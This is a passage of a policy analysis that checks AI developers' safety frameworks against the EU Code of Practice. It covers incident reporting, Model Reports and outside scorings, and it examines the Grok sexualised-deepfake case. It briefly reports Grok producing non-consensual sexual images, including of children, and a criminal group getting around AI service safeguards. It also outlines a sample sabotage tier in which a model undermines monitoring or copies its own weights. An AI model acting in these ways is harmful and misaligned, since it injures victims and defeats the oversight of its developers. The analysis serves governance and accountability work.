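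A company could benefit under this rule from not looking for incidents, so the Code also requires signatories to search for them. A signatory must monitor its models after release and review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users, and firms that build on its models, how to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. For instance, a firm that sells a medical chatbot based on Amazon's Nova might hear about an injured patient long before Amazon does.

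### An invented theft, from March to July

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The first report is due by 6 March and must cover the first seven of the nine items in the European Commission's text of the Code. It might contain the following:

1. **Start and end dates.** The intruder copied the files between 24 and 26 February, as far as the company can tell.
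2. **The harm and the victims.** The company has lost control of its weights, but knows of no attack that used them.
3. **The chain of events.** The intruder logged in to a backup server with an engineer's password.
4. **The model involved.** The report names the model and the version.
5. **Material on the model's involvement.** The company describes the server logs that show the copying.
6. **The company's response.** It has disconnected the server and replaced its passwords.
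7. **Advice to the authorities.** It suggests that they watch for copies of the model online.

The last two items can wait for a later report:

8. **A root cause analysis.** The company finds that its security team did not know the backup server held weights. If the model's own output had contributed to the incident, this item would also cover the prompts and any safeguards that failed.
9. **Related patterns from monitoring.** The logs show two failed attempts on the same server in January.

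A company that does not yet know something has to record the gap in its report, so it can't wait for a complete investigation before filing. Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved:

| Date | What is due or happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company learns of the theft |
| 6 March | Deadline for the first report |
| 3 April | Deadline for the first update |
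| 1 May | Deadline for the second update |
| 20 May | The company resolves the incident |
| 19 July | Deadline for the final report, 60 days later |

The company may be unable to get the weights back, but it can resolve the incident without them. To do so, it has to repair the harm where it can, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that the theft created. Here that would include assessing what the thieves could do with a copy of the model that has no filters. The company finishes this work on 20 May, so it does not owe the update that would have been due on 29 May.

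If someone stole the model and used it in a fatal attack, the company would have ten days to report the death after learning that the model was involved. It would have to keep its records of the incident for at least five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little more willing to report early, although it does not protect them from a fine or a lawsuit over the incident.

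### What the 2025 frameworks promised

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for incidents | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Recording and reporting the nine items | Not met in the text | Not met in the text | Partly met |
| Reporting to the AI Office by a deadline | Not met in the text | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
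| Keeping records for five years | Not met in the text | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |

Microsoft had the best channels for hearing about incidents. It let employees, customers and outsiders report problems with its models, including serious incidents that might threaten public safety or national security. It promised to address the problems and to change its customer documentation if necessary. Its framework did not include a commitment to report incidents to an authority.

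Amazon had "incident escalation and response pathways" for quickly fixing safety problems, including newly discovered jailbreaks. It also shared information about security threats with government agencies and other companies. This helps with defence, but warning others about a group of hackers is different from reporting that Amazon's own model has hurt someone. Keeping records should be easy for Amazon, which already stores data-centre entry logs for at least ten years.

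xAI was the only one of the three to mention notifying authorities about a particular event. If it learned of an imminent threat of a "significantly harmful event", it "may notify" law enforcement if it decided that this was warranted. The wording left xAI free to say nothing. It also covered threats that had not yet materialised, whereas the Code's deadlines mostly concern harm that has already happened. And a call to the police would not inform the AI Office. xAI said it might carry out a post-mortem afterwards, which could supply part of the root cause analysis.

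xAI also had a much larger kind of disaster in mind. Its rules on malicious use focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Under the Code, a single death is enough for a report.

### What Microsoft and Amazon told the OECD

Both companies described their handling of incidents more fully in their answers to the OECD, and Microsoft's were more informative. Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that it reviews every incident afterward and sorts repairs by severity. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are finished. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also opens cases for other services that use similar models. These practices would produce much of what the Code requires in a final report.

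Microsoft also told the OECD that it discloses incidents to government agencies "when required". This statement is closer to the Code than anything in its framework, because Article 55 now requires such disclosure for models with systemic risk.

One of Microsoft's examples shows that incidents can be hard to classify. A criminal group collected customers' login details from public websites, used them to get into generative AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut the group off and obtained a court order to seize a website. The public learned of the case when a court unsealed Microsoft's complaint in January 2025.

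Under the Code, this might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. If the main harm came from illicit images that customers made later, the deadline might be 15 days. A cautious company would use the shorter deadline. The model's provider would have to report the incident, and if a different company ran the service, the two would have to exchange information quickly.

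Amazon answered the OECD in October 2025, almost three months after the duty to report began to apply. It said that it had procedures for triage, escalation and resolution, and that its teams shared what they learned about abuse. When asked whether it reported incidents publicly, Amazon replied that it took a "structured approach" that balanced transparency with security, but did not say whether it reported them. It did not mention the AI Office or any deadline.

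### Were the Grok images a serious incident?

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could post a photograph of a real person, in some cases a child, and ask Grok to undress them. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the total at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them depicting children. The figure for children is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which Vergnolle (2026) links to in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The exact number is uncertain, but it makes little difference to whether xAI had to report.

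The 15-day deadline seems to apply, because the images could have seriously harmed the victims' mental health, and using someone's photograph in this way may infringe EU rules on privacy and data protection. None of the three shorter deadlines fits, because the images did not disrupt infrastructure or breach a computer system, and the published accounts do not link them to a death. xAI would not have needed to file thousands of reports, because the Code allows a company to combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period.

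xAI could have made three objections:

- **The risk is not systemic.** Simple "nudification" apps existed long before Grok, so xAI could argue that the harm is not specific to the most capable models, and that the Code concerns only systemic risk. But the duty in Article 55 is to report serious incidents, and the Act defines those by their results. Grok's place inside X also gave it a reach that most such apps lack.
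- **Another model made the images.** The duties apply to each model separately. If xAI used a separate image generator, that model might not be powerful enough for Article 55. The language model that passed on the request could still have been involved indirectly, and the Code covers indirect involvement.
- **The model was too old.** If the model concerned was Grok 4 or earlier, xAI had until August 2027 to comply. This would be its best argument, but it would fail for a new model from the autumn.

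On the wording alone, the images probably were a serious incident, provided that a model covered by Article 55 took part.

AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* goes further and argues that by signing the chapter xAI committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. That is only partly right, because these examples belong to the wider search for risks, not to the appendix on the four compulsory risks, where AI Forensics places them. xAI could therefore have concluded that these risks were not systemic, though that conclusion would be much harder to defend after the winter of 2025–26.

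The case also shows how the reporting deadline would work. On 2 January Grok's account posted that lapses in safeguards had led to images of minors in minimal clothing, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). The post is poor evidence of what xAI knew, because it came from a chatbot. But the British media regulator Ofcom had contacted X and xAI by 5 January, so xAI must have known by then. Its first report would have been due by 20 January at the latest.

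X and xAI then introduced new restrictions. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters tested Grok again and found it was still making sexualised images of people without their consent. Announcing a fix isn't enough to resolve an incident, so if the restrictions did not control the risk, xAI would have owed further updates by 17 February and 17 March, and so on until they did.

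The Commission eventually acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Whether those provisions applied to Grok was still under debate on 16 January, when *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) discussed the case. Ten days later the Commission opened an investigation of X, as Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The Commission said in its announcement, which IT-Online reproduces, that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm".

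That wording would suit a serious-incident report, but it doesn't settle whether xAI owed one, because the investigation concerns the platform rather than the model, which is what Article 55 covers. The Commission also could not yet have fined xAI under the AI Act, because its enforcement powers were still more than six months away. Vergnolle regards the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it already has. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect the week she wrote, in early December 2026.

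xAI was unusually well placed to notice the problem, because the images appeared on X, where it already monitored Grok. Its 2025 framework had no rule, however, that would have turned such an observation into a report.

### What a company files when nothing has gone wrong

The Code also requires regular filings. Suppose a company plans to launch its first covered model on Friday 1 October 2027:

| Latest date | Filing or decision |
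|---|---|
| 17 September | The company approves its framework, two weeks before launch |
| 24 September | The AI Office has an unredacted copy, within five business days of approval |
| 1 October | The AI Office has the Model Report |
| 1 April 2028 | The AI Office has an updated Model Report, if this is still one of the company's most capable models |

The first date could be earlier, because a company must also approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model is in the systemic-risk class.

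If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 October. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing any important change in the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the test results, so for three weeks after a launch the AI Office might have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it.

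A full Model Report contains much that companies rarely publish. It describes the model's architecture and training, the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. The company must explain how it uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models. The company also outlines its plans for developing the model further over the next six months and how future versions may differ. If the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, for example, that also belongs in the report.

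A company can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Before giving a released model a new tool that would materially change what the model can do, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report. A serious incident involving a similar model from another company can also make an update necessary.

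The yearly framework assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. If the company has departed from its framework, it must explain why, and make a plan if this could happen again. The Code does not require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office automatically. The company must give the Office any resulting update to the framework within five business days, and the Office can ask for records of the company's main decisions.

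Finally, under Commitment 10, a company keeps detailed documentation of each model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after launch, and gives it to the AI Office on request.

### Service cards and public summaries

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI Office the framework and updates | Partly met | Not met in the text | Partly met |
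| Filing a Model Report by launch | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Keeping the Model Report current | Partly met | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Keeping detailed records for ten years | Partly met | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Publishing summaries | **Met** | Partly met | Partly met |

Microsoft had a document that resembled a Model Report. Before a release, its executives received a written recommendation with the case for accepting the remaining risk. The Code requires companies to make a similar case with more evidence and send it to the AI Office. Microsoft would have needed to add a good deal to its document, but it already had a process for writing one.

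Microsoft promised to publish information about each model's capabilities, limitations, tests and risk rating, and to summarise the safeguards in its customer documentation. Together these cover what the Code requires in a public summary. Microsoft also recorded its evaluations in a consistent form, but did not say how long it would keep the records.

Amazon promised to publish information about its safety and security evaluations when it launched a frontier model, for example in a service card, a short public document about the model. The timing matches the Code's. But "information" could mean a few sentences or a full set of results, and Amazon did not promise to explain why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It would test a model again before a major update, but it did not promise to revise the card afterwards.

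xAI listed four things that it "may publish": reviews of whether it was following its framework, benchmark results for major releases, employee surveys, and measures of how much of its code its own models wrote. The last is a good idea, and corresponds to the Model Report's section on using a model to develop other models. Its offer of unredacted versions to government agencies applied only "as necessities dictate", and it did not say who would decide. Under the Code, the AI Office doesn't have to show a special need.

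Microsoft and xAI also expected to publish updates to their frameworks. A complete public version would give the AI Office access, but neither company promised to publish within five business days.

### Who gets to read the reports?

The AI Office receives a Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. EU rules oblige the Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A company publishes only edited summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not require it to publish incident reports.

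There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. A root cause analysis might explain how someone got past a model's filters, which would help the next attacker. Companies are also likely to be more candid in a confidential report. But outside researchers can find mistakes that a small regulator misses, and other developers can't learn from an incident they never hear about. Aviation investigators publish useful accounts of accidents without revealing every technical secret.

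The AI Office could reduce the problem by passing on lessons without naming the company. The Code already requires signatories to consider information from the Office when they look for risks. A short public notice of each serious incident, published after the company had fixed the weakness, would help more, but either the AI Office would have to issue it or the companies would have to volunteer it.

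### What the 2026 versions added

Microsoft now says it investigates serious incidents, reports them to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", and reviews its response afterwards. This is a clear improvement, but Microsoft only **partly meets** the duty to report. It gives no deadlines. Its process covers incidents that may threaten public safety or national security, so an incident like the one with Grok, which mainly harmed people's privacy and dignity, might not qualify.

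Microsoft also promises to report on its tracked capabilities as regulation requires, which could include Model Reports. It will publish material revisions of its framework within 30 days of adopting them. Thirty days is fast enough for publication, but the AI Office should receive its copy within five business days. Microsoft now plans to discuss improvements at least every 12 months instead of every six, which still matches the Code's yearly interval.

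xAI added a whole section on incidents in June 2026. It looks for them through internal testing, automatic alerts, comments on X, and reports from staff, users and firms that build on its models. It promises to investigate causes and effects. When the law makes an incident reportable, xAI "will provide" the authorities with its report within the required deadlines, so the old "may" has gone from the sentence where it mattered most.

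In that sentence, xAI refers to deadlines under "applicable laws and regulations", but for these models the AI Act requires reporting only "without undue delay". The limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days come from the Code, which is voluntary. xAI presumably means to follow them, since it signed the chapter, but on a strict reading it has not promised to. Its framework also doesn't list what a report must contain, and the post-mortem is still optional. xAI therefore **partly meets** the duty, and could meet it by adding a sentence that names the Code.

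xAI's promise of a full risk assessment at least once a year is too slow for its best models. The Code requires one whenever a Model Report needs its six-month update, so a flagship that stays on sale and keeps changing needs two a year. xAI has been releasing new models quickly enough that this may seldom matter, but a model that remained its best for nine months would expose the gap.

No serious-incident report or Model Report that xAI, Microsoft or Amazon has sent to the AI Office appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that they have filed none, because filings under the Code are normally confidential. For example, xAI released Grok 4.5 without a public model card but may still have given the AI Office a Model Report on it.

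## How did other 2025 frameworks and outside scorings compare?

Meta, Cohere, G42, Naver and NVIDIA left many of the same gaps as xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, although several had provisions that those three lacked. Among outside reviewers, METR found most of the elements it looked for in most companies' frameworks, while SaferAI gave the median company 18 per cent. The two results are compatible, and the difference between them helps explain the dispute over whether the Code went beyond existing practice.

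### Five more frameworks

Meta and Cohere published their frameworks in February 2025. Naver (2024) dated its first version 7 August 2024, six months before the Paris deadline. NVIDIA joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. The entries below come from the frameworks of Meta (2025) and Cohere (2025), G42's own summary, and the surveys by METR and by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Risks covered | Acceptance criteria | External assessment | Incident reporting | Governance roles |
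|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks and fraud; chemical and biological weapons | Three levels, set by how much a model helps with a threat scenario | Outside experts, where Meta thinks them relevant | None | A "leadership team" approves releases |
| Cohere | Discrimination, insecure code, malware, child sexual abuse material | Likelihood and severity ratings, with no capability thresholds | Outside penetration tests before significant releases | None identified | Chief Scientist makes the final decision |
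| G42 | Biological threats and cyberattacks | Capability thresholds, with four levels of safeguards | Yearly outside review of the framework | Response plan for breaches of the framework | Four-person governance board |
| Naver | Loss of control and misuse | Matrix of use cases and the need for guardrails | None identified | None identified | Working group refers risks to the board |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Score for likelihood, severity and observability | None identified | None identified | Risk teams that can intervene in launches |

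Meta started with six catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to eight threat scenarios that might lead to them. In one scenario, software runs an entire romance-and-investment scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge today. Of the three main companies, only xAI published anything comparable, and only for biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41 per cent for risk modelling, the highest mark in their study.

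Meta's top threshold was less impressive. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model. If two companies built equally dangerous models in the same month, each could argue that its own was not unique. Meta could also redraw the threshold after seeing a test result. If a model seemed able to carry out a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the disaster. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to its framework, and the model could drop from critical to high. Meta still could not release the model at that level, but it could keep developing it.

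This procedure has some justification, since carrying out one step of an attack is different from causing a catastrophe. But it weakens one of the main benefits of setting criteria in advance, which is that companies cannot then adjust their risk tolerance to suit a release. CSET (2025) considers it critical that companies define their risk tiers beforehand for this reason.

Meta has since fixed part of this in version 2, which requires safeguards once a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, even if other models could do the same. Version 2 also no longer counts general-purpose AI among the existing tools that form the baseline for deciding which dangers are new, so a series of slightly better models can no longer raise that baseline.

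Cohere rejected the approach of looking for dangerous capabilities. In a post about its framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was focused on practical problems for businesses and governments, and "not focused on speculative risks". Its framework rates sample harms in the setting where a customer would use the model. It rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high when a model summarises job applications. For someone using a model to write malware, it rates the severity as high to very high but the likelihood as low, because employers control how staff use their systems.

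These ratings resemble the Code's verbal estimates of probability and severity, which none of the three main companies promised for each risk. Cohere also covered discrimination, which the three left out, but METR's list of the risks in Cohere's framework does not include CBRN, loss of control or manipulation. The low ratings also depend on the customer. Cohere acknowledged that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, and the Code requires companies to consider all foreseeable uses of a model.

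G42's text is the most interesting of the five, partly because SaferAI and METR, two groups that assess other companies' frameworks, helped develop it. G42 promised that whenever a model reached a capability threshold, it would add a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. This almost exactly matches the Code's rule that at least one risk tier must lie above the model. Amazon's framework, which used single thresholds, had no such provision. G42 also clearly described its security target: at the relevant level, it should be highly unlikely that anyone, including criminals and state-sponsored groups, could obtain the weights.

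G42 allowed itself one risky shortcut, presuming that its model was below the threshold if it scored lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that was definitely below. The Code's exemption for similarly safe models is much stricter, because the company must know the reference model well and check for other differences. G42 also planned to introduce its framework in stages, so not all of it was necessarily in place in February 2025. The governance structures and basic security were due in the first six months, and some of the later work was more than a year away.

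Naver's best provision was its aim to evaluate its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. The Code suggests both kinds of trigger point. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 per cent for the frequency of its evaluations, but zero for its security measures, because Naver described none. In version 2.0, Naver manages safety across the life of a service, from planning to checks after launch. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, reports that the old version centred on individual technologies. The change suits a company that combines several models in one search engine, but it takes Naver further from the Code, whose duties apply to each model.

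NVIDIA was the only one of these eight companies to name manipulation as a risk in its first framework. It scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, which can hide the most serious risks. If each factor runs from 1 to 5, for example, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5 × 3) scores 15, the same as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1 × 3). The Code also requires estimates of probability and severity, but a company must then compare the model with capability-based tiers, so a low probability alone cannot hide a dangerous capability.

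### Who signed, and what does refusing change?

Of the five, only Cohere is on the European Commission's list of signatories, which is odd because its framework was probably the furthest from the Code. A company could also sign without having kept its earlier promise to publish a framework. Mistral AI signed the whole Code, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among six Seoul signatories that had not published one.

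Meta announced its refusal in July 2025. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The refusal does not free Meta from any duty in Article 55, but it affects how Meta has to prove compliance:

- **Evidence.** Meta must justify its own methods. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company in this position compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.
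- **Scrutiny.** The guidelines warn that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.
- **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission takes commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. Meta has made none.

CSET argues that the Code indicates how much depth and rigour the EU expects from companies that choose other methods. The Code may therefore influence Meta anyway.

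Meta's version 2 already covers many of the same topics. It adds loss of control as a risk, reports on each major release, and an incident response programme, although Meta will report critical incidents only "as appropriate". The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power. None of the 2025 frameworks from xAI, Microsoft and Amazon described how management would do this, and xAI's June 2026 text names no responsible executive. Meta refused to sign the Code but has moved closer to it on governance than xAI, which signed.

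G42, Naver and NVIDIA are in the same legal position as Meta if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A company whose models are not in that class has no duties under Article 55.

Under the Code, small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff in EU law) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) can ask the AI Office for support or resources in arranging outside evaluation, in addition to using the simpler governance structure. Both categories also have financial limits. These firms must still assess all four specified risks. Of the five companies, only Cohere might qualify, because Meta, G42, Naver and NVIDIA are far too large.

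### Why the same frameworks scored 82 and 18 per cent

METR looked for nine common elements in twelve companies' policies. Its December 2025 survey has the following counts:

| Element | Companies, out of 12 | Missing from these frameworks, among the eight compared here |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | – |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
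| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | xAI, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | xAI, Amazon, Cohere, Naver |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | xAI, Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |

The total is 89 out of a possible 108, or 82 per cent. However, METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a company could get credit for very little text. Under accountability, METR quotes xAI's sentence about unnamed "risk owners" alongside G42's list of the people on its governance board. Under updates, it quotes Naver's promise of continuous revision, which has no interval, reviewer or changelog. METR also credits xAI with capability thresholds, although xAI's two numerical limits applied to how a model behaved with its safeguards on.

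SaferAI's study was much more demanding. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to each of the same twelve companies. They gave each criterion one of seven possible marks between 0 and 100 per cent, with lower marks for commitments that used "may" instead of "will", and weighted the four areas equally. One researcher marked the first three areas and another marked governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. They assessed only the frameworks, so Amazon could get no credit for its uplift study with nearly 800 people, which it reported elsewhere.

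| Company | Governance | Risk treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
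| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34 per cent, and OpenAI came second with 33. Each company's overall score matches the average of its four area scores after rounding. The scores are for the 2025 texts, and Stelling and colleagues did not count Meta's version 2.

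G42's third place calls for some caution because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI was marking a text it had helped to write. G42 ranks third because of its governance score. On the other three areas alone, it would average about 20 per cent, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23 per cent each. This is not evidence of biased marking, since a company advised by a group with firm ideas about risk management is likely to write what that group considers important.

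Other scorers ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI developers on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21 to 20. The Future of Life Institute's index, like AI Lab Watch, ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. These scorers considered research and model cards as well as frameworks, and Meta did better when only written promises counted.

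SaferAI's percentages do not measure compliance with the Code. The researchers note that some of their criteria resemble the Code's provisions, but leave a full mapping to future work. They also give marks for a detailed process even if it is badly designed, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high.

### A framework written for the Code

METR's sample framework, last updated in August 2025, shows what a company might write if it started from the Code. Its contents list includes several subjects that xAI, Microsoft and Amazon left out or barely mentioned: similarly safe models, estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers, the resources of testing teams, incident reporting with deadlines, and record keeping.

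The central part defines risk tiers and the safeguards for each. METR gives these examples:

| Risk | When a model reaches the tier | Some of the required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | It solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Protection of the weights from most malicious attackers; identity checks for users of advanced cyber abilities |
| Chemical and biological weapons | It matches, on biology benchmarks, models whose developers already took precautions at a similar threshold | The same protection of the weights; thousands of hours of attacks without finding a universal jailbreak; no public weights |
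| AI research | It completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | A safety case approved by a governance board and an outside organisation before internal use |
| Sabotage | It could undermine its developer's security, safety research or monitoring | Minimal permissions for AI agents; automatic monitoring of their written reasoning |

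The tiers for cyber offence and AI research are more measurable than most of those in the 2025 frameworks. A tester can time experts on a set of hacking challenges, give the same set to the model, and count how many it solves. The threshold for AI research is also much lower than Amazon's, which required full automation. The company must have protection for the weights ready before it develops a model that reaches the tier, but it doesn't need identity checks until it releases one.

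The sample would also close the gap on models that act against their own developer. METR's imaginary company would secure its weights against a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, scan its code and training data for sabotage, and test whether a model could bypass the controls.

METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code and that its safeguards may be too weak for their tiers. The sample lists all four kinds of CBRN weapon as a risk but leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of the tier, on the grounds that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people and that nuclear material is extremely hard to get. xAI relied on a similar argument about materials, but Amazon's radiological findings on Nova 2.0 Lite have since weakened it.

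For harmful manipulation, METR supplied a placeholder and told companies to define a measurable tier themselves. A company can quickly copy much of a framework's structure, but it has no manipulation threshold to copy because nobody has worked out how to measure one.

### Did the Code only write down existing practice?

CSET says the chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". The opposing view is that the drafters collected and systematized what leading companies were already doing.

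The best evidence for the opposing view is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, an April 2025 study by Lily Stelling and other researchers. They searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, including frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The final Code did not yet exist, so the companies could not have copied these passages from it.

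The researchers did not judge whether any passage would satisfy a measure, and they said that their results did not indicate legal compliance. The final text has ten Commitments on safety and security where the third draft had sixteen, so the matches do not carry over one by one. Still, the study is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of their subjects.

METR's 82 per cent seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because METR counted in December 2025, after some companies had revised their texts. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, promises a review at least once a year, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or the company's adherence to it "has been materially undermined". The Code's Measure 1.3 has almost the same wording, so the company had probably followed the Code.

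For CSET's view, the strongest evidence is in the individual marks from SaferAI's later study, on points that correspond closely to duties in the Code:

- All twelve companies scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Code forbids retaliation against evaluators who publish, and limits how long a company can delay them.
- No company scored above 10 per cent on a process for finding new kinds of risk, which Commitment 2 requires.
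- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Both are in the Code's model structure.
- Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both made it optional.

CSET also cites a report finding that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Code's "state of the art" standard for evaluations is meant to exceed even best practice.

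A partly fair objection to SaferAI's scores is that they cover only written promises. Amazon's testing, for example, improved faster than its framework. But a company can drop a voluntary practice without telling anyone, and much of what the Code adds is a commitment to a regulator.

CSET therefore seems right about most companies, and about the duties that give outsiders power over a company or information about it. But "far beyond" is too strong for the basic design, because companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and tying safeguards to them before the Code existed, and Anthropic and OpenAI had worked out parts of this in detail. The phrase is fair for harmful manipulation. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list it as a risk, and Google DeepMind added it after the final Code came out.
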